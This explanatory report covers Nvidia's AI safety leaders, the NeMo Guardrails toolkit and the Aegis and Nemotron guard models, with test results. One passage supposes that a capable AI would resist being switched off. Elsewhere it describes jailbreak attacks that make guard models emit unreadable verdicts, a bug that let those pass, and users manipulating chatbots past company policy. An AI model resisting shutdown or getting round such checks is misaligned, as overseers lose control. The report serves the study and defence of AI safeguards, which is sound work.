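# Nvidia's AI safety and trustworthy-AI leaders: NeMo Guardrails, Aegis and the company's safety policy

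## Who leads AI safety and trustworthy AI at Nvidia?

Nvidia is an American company that designs the processors on which most AI developers train and run their models. It also builds its own models and publishes software, datasets and models that other companies can use to make their AI systems safer. The best known of these is NeMo Guardrails, a free toolkit released in April 2023 that developers use to keep a chatbot within limits they set. Applied researchers build these tools, and their most visible senior figure is Jonathan Cohen. Nikki Pope, a lawyer, heads the programme that Nvidia calls trustworthy AI, which applies the company's principles on privacy, safety, transparency and nondiscrimination to its own models.

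### Some terms

A large language model (LLM) learns from text and answers a written request, called the prompt, with a written response. It builds the response piece by piece, each time predicting what is likely to come next. This doesn't guarantee that the response is true, polite or lawful, so developers add safety measures, some inside the model and some around it.

Alignment training changes the model's own behaviour, for example so that it refuses to explain how to send a bomb by post. In the most common method, people judge the model's responses, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. *Aegis*, an Nvidia paper on detecting harmful content (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), lists the drawbacks: the training is expensive, developers have to specify the harmful content in advance, and users still find ways around it.

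A guardrail, or rail, is a check or rule that developers apply around a model while it runs, without changing the model. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, describes guardrails as sitting between the user and the LLM. Often a guard model does the checking. This second model labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, usually with the type of harm, using a list of harms called a risk taxonomy. Nvidia's researchers offer guardrails as a supplement to alignment training, not a replacement for it. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), the paper on the toolkit, also tells developers to test their rails thoroughly before deploying an application.

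### The researchers

Cohen introduced NeMo Guardrails to the press. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023) gives his title on 25 April 2023 as vice president of applied research. He had the same title when he appeared on Nvidia's own podcast to discuss Nemotron, the company's family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The episode is undated, but another guest mentions that OpenAI had just released its gpt-oss models, which came out in August 2025. Cohen's post is therefore certain only up to the second half of 2025.

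An undated biography on Nvidia's Japanese blog lists Jonathan Cohen under an older title, senior director for AI software. According to the biography, he spent eight years at Nvidia in engineering and research and three at Apple as a director of engineering, then returned to Nvidia to lead its speech and language software. That software includes NeMo, the platform that contains the guardrails toolkit. NeMo also covers training, customising and deploying models, so safety is one part of a much larger job.

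Cohen is listed last on the toolkit's paper, a position computer scientists usually reserve for the project's senior person. Traian Rebedea and Razvan Dinu share first authorship as equal contributors, which normally means they did most of the work. The paper dates from October 2023, and their posts as of late 2026 are unconfirmed.

*Aegis* is more explicit about who did what, ending with a list of contributions. Shaona Ghosh is the main author, Prasoon Varshney evaluated the individual models and Erick Galinkin tested them against jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training). Christopher Parisien's entry is only "Management". This is good evidence that Parisien supervised the project, but it describes a role on one paper in April 2024, not a job title. Neither Parisien nor Ghosh has a confirmed job title for late 2026.

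Other people at Nvidia now work on safety. In September, Nvidia (2026) announced a platform for monitoring AI agents, and the announcement listed four other names.

### The head of AI and legal ethics

Pope came to AI through criminal justice. In Tech'ed Up's *AI Mythbusting*, a podcast interview from about 2024, she traces her interest to 2005, when she joined the advisory board of the Northern California Innocence Project, which works to clear wrongly convicted people. According to Nvidia's *Nikki Pope*, a company biography, she practised law at Cooley for ten years and later became managing director of the High Tech Law Institute at Santa Clara University. Her research there dealt with the predictive algorithms that courts use in sentencing and bail decisions. Then a former Cooley partner who had moved to Nvidia called to offer her a newly created post, head of AI and legal ethics. By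 her own account she did not know what that was, but she joined in 2020.

Pope's job is partly advisory. According to another Nvidia biography, she works with business units and product teams to build the trustworthy AI principles into the company's models. In the interview, she describes a wider role that covers the vendors Nvidia works with, the data it trains on, and the uses of AI it will and will not support.

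Nikki Pope's title varies from one event to the next. CES, the consumer electronics show, billed her in January 2024 as global lead for AI and legal ethics. Two months later she appeared on a panel as senior director, according to Futurum Group's *AI in Context* (2024). Black Hat's *Nikki Pope*, a speaker page for a security conference in August 2024, lists her as in-house counsel and leader of the trustworthy AI initiative. These titles seem to describe one job, and the Black Hat page is the latest dated confirmation that she held it. She very probably still does, because Nvidia's sustainability report for the year to 25 January 2026 says that the head of AI and legal ethics leads the trustworthy AI work, though it does not name the holder.

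### Where research and law meet

According to the same sustainability report, the two sides work together often. Product and risk teams support Pope's office and work with engineering, security and safety staff, while the legal and AI safety teams jointly monitor new regulation. An internal AI Ethics Committee, with members from engineering, research, business, public policy and legal, advises on the development of generative AI. The report's word "advises" leaves open what happens when a product team disagrees with the committee.

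Ghosh and colleagues thank Pope in their acknowledgements for reviewing their risk taxonomy. It makes sense to ask a lawyer, because whoever draws up the taxonomy decides which harms a guard model has a label for and where to draw the line between, say, medical information and unlicensed medical advice. Those are policy decisions as much as technical ones. Several of the categories are also close to law, including privacy, copyright, unauthorised advice and high-risk government decision-making. The last is near Pope's old research subject, but the paper doesn't describe what changes she made, if any.

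Nvidia's legal and research leaders worked together most closely on the company's frontier risk document, which explains how Nvidia assesses the dangers of its most capable models. Pope, the head of legal ethics, and Parisien, the manager of the Aegis research, wrote it with Barnaby Simkin and Leon Derczynski. Simkin's and Derczynski's posts as of late 2026 are unconfirmed. The same mix of staff spoke to customers at *Navigating Critical Challenges in AI Governance*, a session at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2025. The speakers were a vice president of software product security, a director of AI services, a principal research scientist and a senior director of AI and legal ethics.

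### Cohen on guardrails as a business need

Apart from their papers, most of these leaders' public statements come from Cohen and Pope, who mean rather different things by "safety."

Cohen is mainly concerned with whether a company can trust the AI it deploys. At the 2023 launch he called safety "an industrywide concern". According to AIwire's *Nvidia's AI Safety Tool Protects Against Bot Hallucinations*, he also told reporters that the community had to work on the problem together, and that this was why the toolkit was open source. He was open about a commercial reason too, telling SiliconANGLE that LLMs are hard to use "if you're afraid of what they might say". Nvidia gains whenever companies run more AI, as Cohen's colleague Bryan Catanzaro says openly on the Nvidia podcast. A free tool that reassures nervous customers serves that interest, which helps explain why Cohen's examples are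 nearly all about businesses.

He also said at the launch that the guardrails system "solves that problem". His later account is more careful and more believable. In Fiddler AI's *Inference, Guardrails, and Observability for LLMs with Jonathan Cohen*, an interview from 2024 or 2025, he says that Nvidia is not going to solve guardrails, any more than one company could solve computer security. He says this was the thinking from the start, and that the toolkit is meant to coordinate techniques that other people develop. He recommends running it with Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta.

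Cohen gives his fullest account of why businesses need guardrails in the same interview. A customer might, for example, talk a company's customer-service chatbot into a discount that company policy forbids. Traditional computer security protects a structured interface, where a programmer can list the permitted requests, but an attacker can manipulate a chatbot through the conversation itself. Cohen sees a trade-off between scripted systems, which say only what their designers wrote but are too limited to help much, and open-ended LLMs, which can help with almost anything but are hard to constrain. He argues that most businesses want something narrow. An AI that checks receipts against the reimbursement policy, for example, does not need to discuss the French Revolution. Nvidia has been working on a similarly narrow chatbot to answer its staff's questions about employee benefits, which must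 not tell them which stocks to buy for their pensions.

Cohen thinks of these systems as "digital employees". Companies already train their human staff in policy, monitor their calls and correct their mistakes, and in his view chief executives do not worry much about whether the staff will obey. He sees no reason why the problem should be harder to solve with AI.

Companies can rely on their employees partly because employees can lose their jobs or end up in court. A customer who charms one clerk into a discount can't count on the same words working on every clerk, whereas a prompt that gets past one copy of a chatbot will often get past all of them. The interviewer, Krishna Gade of Fiddler AI, asked whether the model's developer, the company that deploys it or the supplier of the guardrails would be liable when a system goes wrong. Cohen called the question complicated and, using the same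 analogy, replied that a company is responsible for its human and its digital employees alike. That answer makes Nvidia's customers responsible, but he did not say what share of the liability, if any, a supplier such as Nvidia should carry.

### Pope on present harms

Pope dislikes describing LLMs in human terms, which Cohen finds useful. In the Tech'ed Up interview she objects to saying that one "talks with" ChatGPT and to calling an LLM's false statements "hallucinations". People hallucinate, she says, and LLMs produce incorrect information. She expects colleagues at Nvidia to laugh at hearing this from her again. She compares an LLM to a toaster, which you turn down if it burns the toast. Cohen says that he does not mean to anthropomorphise the technology and that comparing it with people simply helps him think about it. The difference matters a little for safety, because thinking of an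 LLM as an employee suggests instructing and supervising it, while thinking of it as an appliance makes its faults the manufacturer's problem as well as the owner's.

Pope's main argument is that regulators should look at existential threats to individual lives, though in debates on AI the phrase "existential threat" usually means a threat to the survival of humanity. One of her examples is a man in Detroit whom police arrested in front of his wife and children after facial recognition software misidentified him. By her account, he went to jail, had a heart attack and lost his job, which threatened his family's existence. Another is a single mother whose mortgage application goes to a model trained on data biased against single mothers. Pope says these things are already happening and should be dealt with now.

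Pope also says she has never understood how AI could threaten humanity "if all you have to do is unplug the computer". This is her weakest argument. People who worry about losing control of AI expect a capable enough system to resist being switched off, since it cannot reach its goal once it is off. Nvidia's way of distributing models would also make them hard to unplug. Cohen told Fiddler AI that customers can run the company's packaged models in any cloud, or on private machines with no outside connection, and that Nvidia does not operate them. Once other people have thousands of copies, no one can shut them all down. Pope's case for attending to present harms does not depend on this argument and is stronger without it.

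She describes testing an image generator for bias in the technology's early days. She asked for an American company CEO and got four middle-aged white men. When she added "diverse", some of the men had different hair. After more attempts she got one Asian man, but never a woman or a Black person. She says results have since become much better, and credits developers who made their training data more representative or added guardrails afterwards. Her example shows the kind of failure that Nvidia's nondiscrimination principle is about, though a few prompts to one unnamed system are not a measurement of bias.

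Pope calls language her passion project. The world has about 7,000 languages, and AI works well in only a handful of them. She imagines a Swahili speaker with a pregnancy complication whose clinic relies on an AI that does not properly understand her. She thinks running English data through a dictionary will not fix this, because it misses the slang and local words that a diagnosis may depend on. She also thinks it would be "presumptuous" for a technology company to arrive with the solution. Her model is Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand. It got the agreement of the community's elders, collected recordings of people telling stories and reading aloud, and built its own speech recognition system. It now licenses the system to others, and the money goes back to the community. At the time of the interview, Pope was forming a group of Nvidia employees to help other communities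 build AI on their own terms.

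## How does NeMo Guardrails control a chatbot, and how well does it work?

NeMo Guardrails is a program that runs between a chatbot's users and the LLM that writes its responses. Messages pass through it in both directions, so it can block or alter them, or decide what the LLM does next. A developer can replace the LLM with another company's model and keep the same rules.

At its simplest, a rail is any function that returns a yes or no about a piece of text, according to *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026), a tutorial from Red Hat, a software company that helps develop the toolkit. A check that a message is under 100 characters would count. Rails that depend on what a message means are more difficult, and the toolkit uses an LLM for those.

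### From a message to a rule

Developers write dialogue rules in Colang, a language Nvidia designed as a mix of English and Python. A rule starts from a canonical form, a short phrase for what a message means. In an example from Nvidia's 2023 technical introduction, the canonical form is "express greeting", and the developer lists a few sample messages under it, such as "Hi" and "Hey there!". The developer then writes a flow, which sets out what should happen and in what order. In this example, the bot returns the user's greeting and asks how they are.

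Suppose a bank does not want its chatbot to discuss politics. The developer defines a canonical form, "ask about politics", and gives some sample questions. The developer also writes a flow in which the step after such a question is "inform cannot answer". A customer then asks which party would be better for house prices. The 2023 paper, *NeMo Guardrails*, divides what happens next into three stages:

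1. The toolkit finds the sample messages closest in meaning to the customer's question. It puts them into a prompt, along with a description of the bot and the conversation so far, and the LLM produces a canonical form for the new message. Here that should be "ask about politics".
2. The runtime, the part of the toolkit that carries out Colang rules, looks for a flow that matches. It finds the politics flow and takes the next step from it, "inform cannot answer".
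3. The LLM writes a message to fit that step, and the customer reads a polite refusal. The developer can also fix the wording in advance.

When no flow matches, as often happens, the LLM proposes the next step itself, using the existing flows as a pattern. In the paper's example, a travel bot has a flow for booking bus tickets, and if a customer wants a flight, the LLM should come up with a similar flow for flights. Older dialogue systems could not do this because their designers had to list every kind of request beforehand. But the developer must again rely on the LLM for anything nobody foresaw.

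Even a well-written flow only works if the LLM gives the message the right canonical form. The researchers tested this on 231 messages to a bank, covering 77 kinds of request. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced the right form 77% of the time when it could draw on all the sample messages, but only 50% when it had one sample for each form. OpenAI's newer gpt-3.5-turbo scored 38%, partly because it tended to word the forms differently. Its score rose to 73% when the researchers accepted forms that were close in meaning. Telling 77 kinds of banking request apart is harder than telling politics from banking, so a simple topic rule should do better. Still, a Colang rule is less certain than an ordinary line of code, because whether it applies depends on an LLM's output.

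### Checking facts and harm

The 2023 version also had rails that check content, and they too worked by putting a question to an LLM.

The fact-checking rail is for bots that answer from documents. The toolkit gives the LLM the relevant passage and the bot's response, and asks for a yes or no on whether the passage supports the response. Where there is no document, the hallucination rail collects several responses to the same question and has an LLM check whether one of them agrees with the others. This method relies on invented facts tending to change between attempts, so it won't catch a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

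Two moderation rails prompt an LLM to check messages. Before the main LLM responds, the input rail checks whether the user's message would make a model break its moderation policies. The output rail checks whether the response is legal, ethical and harmless. The developer chooses what happens when a check fails. In the paper's examples, the bot replaces a response that fails the fact check with a message that it does not know the answer, but it leaves a suspected hallucination in place and adds a warning.

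Nvidia now sorts rails into five types, according to where they act:

- Input rails act on the user's message. They can reject it or alter it, for example by masking personal details.
- Dialog rails are the canonical forms and flows described above.
- Retrieval rails act on passages that the bot has fetched from a document store, before the LLM sees them.
- Execution rails check what goes into and comes out of the tools that an LLM calls, such as a payment system.
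- Output rails act on the response before the user sees it.

In the 2023 paper, "execution rail" meant any check written as custom code, including moderation. Input and output rails are the most common types, according to *Guardrail Types* in Nvidia's current documentation. The original idea was to use Colang to control the course of a conversation, and Nvidia still believes this sets the toolkit apart, but most developers seem to want filters on the input and output.

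### The 2023 tests

Nvidia's researchers tested the moderation rails on 200 prompts from two public datasets. Half were harmful, drawn from the prompts that people had rated most successful at getting bad responses out of a model. The other half were ordinary requests for help. In the rows without rails, "blocked" means the model itself did not respond.

| Model and rails | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
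|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, no rails | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003, input rail only | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003, both rails | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, no rails | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, both rails | close to 99% | 2% |

The rails made a much larger difference to text-davinci-003, which refused few harmful prompts by itself, than to gpt-3.5-turbo. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they blocked about six more harmful prompts in 100, but also blocked two helpful ones. With a sample this small, one miss in 100 is consistent with a true miss rate of about 5%. The helpful prompts were also easy cases, so they show little about how the rails treat harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about fatal doses.

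The researchers tested the fact-checking rail on equal numbers of correct answers and plausible false ones written by text-davinci-003. Both models judged about 80% of them correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That is accurate enough to flag possible errors, but a company that needs its bot's facts to be right could not rely on it.

The hallucination test had only 20 questions, all based on false premises. One asked when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. A model succeeded if it declined to answer or warned that its response might be wrong. gpt-3.5-turbo succeeded on 13 questions (65%) alone and 19 (95%) with the rail. The paper's appendix gives a slightly smaller gain, 25%. The bigger problem is that a rail that flagged every answer would have scored 100%, so the test could not measure how often the rail casts doubt on a true answer.

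An LLM was the judge in all these tests. If a model does not recognise a request as harmful, asking it a second question may not help much. Both OpenAI models are also long out of date. Newer ones are probably better judges, but they also refuse more harmful requests without rails, so the benefit of adding rails today could be larger or smaller than it was in 2023.

The paper advises developers to avoid using the toolkit as a stand-alone solution where possible, especially for safety. It describes the example rails as demonstrations that developers should strengthen before use. Nvidia's project page still cautions that the built-in rails may not suit a given product, and it calls the evaluation of chatbot safety an open research question.

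Each stage of the three-stage method needs the result of the one before, so the LLM calls have to run in sequence. According to the paper, a response takes about three times as long and costs about three times as much as a normal one.

### From prompted checks to guard models

In 2023 the researchers hoped to supplement these prompted checks with models customised for the job. The toolkit can now call Nvidia's own guard models to check for harmful content, off-topic requests and jailbreaks. Version 0.21.0 added an optional engine, IORails, which runs these checks in parallel, according to Nvidia's *Release Notes*. A small model trained for one task should be faster than a large one following a written instruction, and running the checks in parallel reduces the wait.

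NeMo Guardrails still supports prompted checks. Since version 0.24.0, developers can run several in a row, each with its own prompt and model, and the sequence stops as soon as one blocks the message. Developers can also still write dialogue rules in Colang.

Using more models creates more places where a check can fail unnoticed. According to the release notes, versions before 0.24.0 could treat a content-safety result as a pass when the software could not read it. The software now reports an error instead. If an output check fails while a response is streaming to the user, IORails now blocks the response. The next release, 0.24.1, let the content-safety rails read the output of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 guard model. Such bugs are normal in software that is still changing quickly, but they mean a company's protection can depend on which version it has installed as well as which rails it has chosen.

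Several large suppliers now build on the toolkit. Red Hat includes it in OpenShift AI, a platform where companies run their models. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* explains how to apply one set of rails to AI agents' tool calls. Mitchell (2026) reported in *F5 & NVIDIA tie up on AI guardrails for production* that F5, which sells network and application security, connected its own guardrail product to Nvidia's in July. F5's software inspects prompts and responses, while Nvidia's applies the rules inside each application.

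These deals make the toolkit easy to obtain, but they do not show how many working chatbots depend on it. Nvidia may know more than it has published, because the software sends it anonymous usage data unless the developer opts out. The company has promised to share adoption trends. For agents, Nvidia has also begun to add protection outside the application. The platform it announced in September relies on runtime sandboxing, which limits what an agent can reach, and on hardware monitoring (Daws, 2026, *NVIDIA and over 100 partners launch open AI agent safety platform*).

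### Independent tests in 2025 and 2026

The most favourable outside result comes from Enkrypt AI, which sells competing guardrails and so had no reason to flatter Nvidia's. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested Nvidia's toolkit with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as the model. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how much unsafe content a classifier catches with how often the content it flags is unsafe. The toolkit scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on five sets of attacks, well ahead of Meta's Llama Guard on most of them.

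The toolkit did less well on harmless prompts. It scored 0.64 on a set that resembled jailbreaks, against 0.86 for Llama Guard. On a set of everyday requests it scored 0.86, the lowest of the 22 configurations compared. A company that installed the toolkit in this form would have stopped most attacks but also blocked a fair number of its customers' harmless requests.

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, tested the prompted rails in a different setting, an LLM that reads security alerts for a company's analysts. They adapted the standard rails slightly for this use. The unprotected model detected 25.0% of 200 hostile inputs. With the rails, it detected 94.5%, and the system wrongly blocked only one of 1,000 harmless log entries. The same model judged the inputs in both cases, so the gain presumably came from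 the rail's more specific instructions. Log entries are repetitive, though, and much less varied than what people type into a chatbot.

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a benchmark, reports a much poorer result for an input rail modelled on Nvidia's and run on Vicuna-13b, an older open-weight model. On unfamiliar data, only about 3% of the rail's alarms were correct, against 16% for the model's own refusals. When nearly all prompts are harmless, as they are in most real chatbots, even a modest error rate produces mostly false alarms. The figure probably reflects the model's weakness at judging prompts more than the toolkit's design, but a developer who runs the prompted rails on a small, cheap model could get similar results.

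Measurements of delay differ even more. Koutidis and colleagues saw the median time per request rise from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. They ran a mid-sized model on a single desktop-class machine, and every harmless request needed three full LLM calls. The baseline was also a quick yes-or-no classification, so the ratio exaggerates the slowdown a chatbot's users would notice. When the researchers put a much smaller model in front to decide which requests needed the full check, the median fell to 0.18 seconds, but detection dropped to 58.0%. They concluded that the rails were too slow for automatic control and better suited to processes where a person approves each action.

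With a commercially hosted model, Kuamr and colleagues measured average times of 0.7 to 1.0 seconds. In *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, the blogger zihaoliu expected the delay to triple but found a median increase of 443 milliseconds, or 6.8%, which was too small to distinguish from chance in that experiment. Nvidia advertises about half a second for five guardrails running in parallel on its processors, and up to 1.5 times better compliance with a company's policies. Because compliance cannot exceed 100%, a 1.5-fold gain is possible only if the unprotected system followed the policies at most two-thirds of the time. The ratio alone does not show how many violations still get through.

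The industry has no agreed test that would settle these differences. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis made in partnership with Nvidia, points out that there is no common standard even for guard models. Nvidia supplies an evaluation tool that measures policy compliance, delay and the amount of text the LLM has to process. Because published results vary so much with the model and the kind of traffic, running this tool on a chatbot's own rules is probably a better guide for a developer than any of those results.

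## What are Aegis and the Nemotron safety models, and how accurate are they?

Aegis was Nvidia's original name for two datasets of safety-labeled conversations and the guard models it trained on them. The company has since moved the datasets and models into its Nemotron family and added guard models that handle other languages, customers' own rules, and images. Most of the guard models beat Llama Guard, the Meta model that Nvidia started from, but a Chinese rival did better in an independent 2026 comparison.

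### The first dataset

Training a guard model requires many correctly labelled examples of safe and unsafe text. Ghosh and colleagues took prompts from a public dataset that Anthropic collected to make its assistants harmless, and used Mistral, an open-weight model, to write responses. By April 2024 they had 26,541 examples, ranging from single prompts to conversations of several turns. Twelve annotators, all living in the United States, labelled them. Eight had backgrounds in creative writing and four in engineering.

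Each example received at least three labels from a taxonomy of 13 main categories. A written policy set the boundary of each category. Under criminal planning, for example, a response may explain how people commit a crime, but not in enough detail to serve as instructions. Annotators could choose "Other" and describe any harm not on the list, which led to nine more categories, including malware and fraud.

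The annotators agreed about 74% of the time. They had regular training and a shared set of examples, so much of the disagreement probably came from the material itself. Criminal planning had 2,979 examples, but threats had only 91 and sexual content involving minors only 66, so a model had little to learn from in two very serious categories.

### Defensive and Permissive models

Some messages are ambiguous without more context. The annotators' instructions give the example "Off-course you want to hurt me!", which could be a joke or a cry for help. For these cases the researchers added a "Needs Caution" label, which covers 3,461 examples, or 13% of the dataset.

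A guard model that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" has to classify these cases as one or the other. The researchers therefore trained two versions of Llama Guard further, using 11,000 examples. The Defensive version counts Needs Caution as unsafe, and the Permissive version counts it as safe. A children's tutoring service might use the Defensive version, while a game with dark humour might use the Permissive one. The table gives their F1 scores.

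| Model | Aegis test set | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Defensive | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Permissive | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The new models have an advantage on Aegis's own test set because they were trained on data labeled under the same policy. Llama Guard was using Meta's list of harms, which, for example, has no category for profanity.

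Another measure in the same results suggests that this explains most of the gain. The area under the precision-recall curve shows how well a model ranks unsafe text above safe text, regardless of where it sets the cut-off. Llama Guard scored 0.930 on the Aegis test set and both new models scored 0.941. Llama Guard already ranked the examples almost as well, so the extra training seems mainly to have moved the cut-off. The test set is also mostly unsafe, so a model that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 0.79 if Needs Caution counted as unsafe, or 0.70 if it counted as safe.

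The other two test sets are fairer, since neither Nvidia nor Meta made them. On OpenAI's set, the Defensive model did worse than Llama Guard and the Permissive one did about the same. Both models did better than Llama Guard on ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages to a chatbot. This is the best evidence that the training helped.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried to jailbreak the guard models. Prompts from an automated attack method succeeded against Llama Guard 67% of the time and against a further-trained version 33% of the time. Most successful attacks made the model write nonsense or nothing, rather than a verdict of "safe". This makes the old NeMo Guardrails bug more serious, because it let unreadable results pass.

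### Choosing among several guard models

A company with several guard models has to decide which to trust, and the best choice may change as its users and rules change. Ghosh and colleagues proposed a system that learns this from feedback, using an established method called exponential weights. Every model starts with a weight of 1, and each new message is one round:

1. Each model labels the message as safe or unsafe.
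2. The system picks one model at random and uses its label. A model's chance of being picked is its weight divided by the total of all the weights.
3. A reviewer gives the correct label, which determines each model's loss. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer.
4. The system multiplies each model's weight by exp(−0.05 × loss).

Suppose three models each start with a one-in-three chance of being picked. One makes 20 errors while the others make none. Its weight falls to exp(−1), or about 0.37, and the other two stay at 1, so its chance of being picked is now 0.37 divided by 2.37, or about 16%. After 60 errors, its chance would be about 2%.

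The method has a mathematical limit on regret, meaning the extra errors the system makes compared with always using the model that turns out to be best. With K models and T messages, regret grows no faster than √(T log K), up to a constant. Four times as many messages only doubles this limit, so the limit on extra errors per message shrinks towards zero. But the guarantee is only relative to the best model in the group, and if all three miss the same kind of attack, the system will miss it too.

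Because no company can have a person review every message, the researchers suggested short periods of human feedback, followed by much longer periods in which the best model works alone. They also tried adding random noise to the weights, which helps the system switch to another model when the leading one gets worse.

In the test, the system worked through OpenAI's moderation set and gradually settled on the model that agreed most with GPT-4, which stood in for the human reviewer. But GPT-4 had recognised only 89% of the prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly dangerous prompts, while the Permissive model caught 98% and the Defensive model caught all of them. The test shows that the method can follow a reviewer's judgements, but not that it would make a company's moderation more accurate.

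### Aegis 2.0

The second dataset, described in *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), came out in January 2025 and has 34,248 samples. About half are prompts alone, and half are prompts with responses. The researchers added prompts from three more public sources, including known jailbreaks. The taxonomy now had 12 core categories and nine finer ones that came from the descriptions annotators wrote under "Other".

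Nvidia mainly wanted to create a dataset that companies could use commercially. WildGuard, a strong guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained mostly on text generated by GPT-4, and OpenAI's terms restrict what companies can build with such text. Nvidia used only models whose licences allow commercial use.

The researchers also needed separate labels for the chatbot's responses, because the annotators had judged whole conversations. If a user asked for a bomb recipe and the chatbot refused, the conversation could be labeled unsafe even though the response was fine. For conversations marked unsafe, a jury of three LLMs (Mixtral, Mistral-NeMo and Gemma 2) judged the response separately, and the majority decided. In one comparison, the F1 score on WildGuard's test of responses was 0.75 with the jury's labels and 0.51 without them.

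Refusals were also scarce, because the Mistral model that wrote the responses tended to comply with harmful requests. The team had Gemma 2 write 5,200 refusals in various styles, such as explaining the consequences or offering other help. Adding them raised the average score only slightly, from 0.803 to 0.808.

The quality of the human labels is harder to judge for the 2025 dataset than for the first. The 2025 paper repeats the first paper's figures of 86,736 labels and 74% agreement. These probably describe the earlier, smaller dataset, because three labels for each of the 29,048 human-labelled samples in the new one would come to 87,144.

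Nvidia trained new guard models on Aegis 2.0, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1. One version also learned from conversations in which a chatbot has to stay on a set topic. Their F1 scores on other developers' tests were:

| Model | OpenAI prompts | WildGuard prompts | WildGuard responses | XSTest responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.788 | 0.768 | 0.700 | 0.904 | 0.790 |
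| WildGuard | 0.721 | 0.889 | 0.754 | 0.947 | 0.828 |
| Aegis 2.0 model | 0.770 | 0.821 | 0.757 | 0.883 | 0.808 |
| Aegis 2.0 model with topic data | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.775 | 0.862 | 0.816 |

The paper gives Llama Guard 3's average as 0.764, but the model's four scores average 0.790. That makes Nvidia's lead about 0.02 or 0.03, roughly half of what the printed averages suggest. WildGuard is still slightly ahead overall, helped by the last three columns, which resemble its training data. Both Nvidia models beat WildGuard on OpenAI's set, which favours neither WildGuard nor Nvidia.

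### A jury chosen to agree with WildGuard

The way Nvidia's researchers produced their labels complicates the comparison with WildGuard. WildGuard's licence prevented them from using its labels directly, so they tested four LLMs with eight versions of the instructions on 2,000 samples and chose the combination that agreed most with WildGuard's labels.

The jury's labels therefore reflect WildGuard's standard for a harmful response, probably including some of its mistakes. When a model trained on these labels performs about as well as WildGuard on responses, that is partly because the researchers selected for it, so the similar performance is weak evidence that either model is right. WildGuard was trained on text from GPT-4, so some of GPT-4's judgement may also have reached Aegis 2.0 indirectly, though none of its text did.

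The choice also affects Aegis 2.0's own test set. On responses there, WildGuard scored 0.835 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.657. WildGuard may be better, but it also had an advantage because the jury that supplied many of the labels was chosen for agreeing with it. Checking the jury against a few thousand human labels for individual responses would have settled the question. The results for prompts are more trustworthy because people labeled them.

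### From Aegis to Nemotron

Nvidia has since renamed most of this work. According to *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025), Aegis 2.0 is now Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2, and its guard model, originally Llama-3.1-AegisGuard, is now Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2. Nvidia's online catalogue uses another name, NemoGuard, for a model trained on Aegis 2.0.

The change seems to be a matter of branding. In late 2025, Nvidia presented Safety Guard as part of Nemotron, alongside models for reading documents and understanding video. The taxonomy stayed the same, so the "Nemotron" and "Aegis" test sets both use Nvidia's own categories, which may help its models score well.

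| Release | Model | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Safety Guard 8B v3 | Nine languages |
| November 2025 | Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Customers' own policies, with reasons |
| March 2026 | Nemotron 3 Content Safety | Images |
| June 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | All of these in one model |

The "8B" and "4B" give the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Smaller models are cheaper to run.

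### More languages

The Aegis 2.0 model was trained almost entirely on English data, and its F1 score averaged only 0.64 across a set of multilingual tests. Joshi and colleagues built the data for version 3 from the English dataset without new human annotators. An LLM picked out the samples that depend on a particular culture. A second LLM rewrote them for each target culture, for example by replacing an ethnic joke with one that people in India would recognise. Google Translate then translated everything into eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Thai.

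To catch errors, the team translated each sample back into English and discarded it if an earlier Nvidia guard model now gave it a different label. Adding jailbreaks brought the dataset to 386,661 samples.

The new model averaged 0.842, just ahead of PolyGuard, a rival multilingual model, at 0.831. Each did best on its own developers' test data. On the four tests that neither team made, version 3 averaged 0.88 and PolyGuard 0.85. At least two of those four are collections of harmful prompts, so they are of little use for measuring false alarms.

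Cultural rewriting added only about 0.01 to the average, and most of the improvement came from training in several languages. The rewriting was often shallow. GPT-4o rated it 3.74 out of 5, and it left some samples unchanged. Because it was done in English with a fixed taxonomy, it could also miss harms that exist only in one culture, a concern similar to Pope's objection to translated data.

### Customers' own policies

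Many companies need rules that are not in any general taxonomy. With the reasoning model, a developer writes a policy in ordinary language and sends it along with the conversation. In Nvidia's example, the policy forbids investment advice, and a chatbot has told a user to put half of their portfolio into Bitcoin. The guard model checks the user's message and the chatbot's reply against the policy. It can write a short explanation before giving its verdict, but developers can turn this off to save time.

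Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, tested the idea on larger research models with 8 billion parameters. Reasoning raised the average F1 score only slightly on standard harms, from 0.832 to 0.841, and more on custom policies, from 0.845 to 0.878. When the researchers cut the reasoning from about 300 tokens (pieces of words) to about 15, the score held steady on standard harms but fell to 0.854 on custom policies. Nvidia trained the released model on one-sentence explanations for speed, so it may have lost much of the benefit on custom policies, which are its main purpose.

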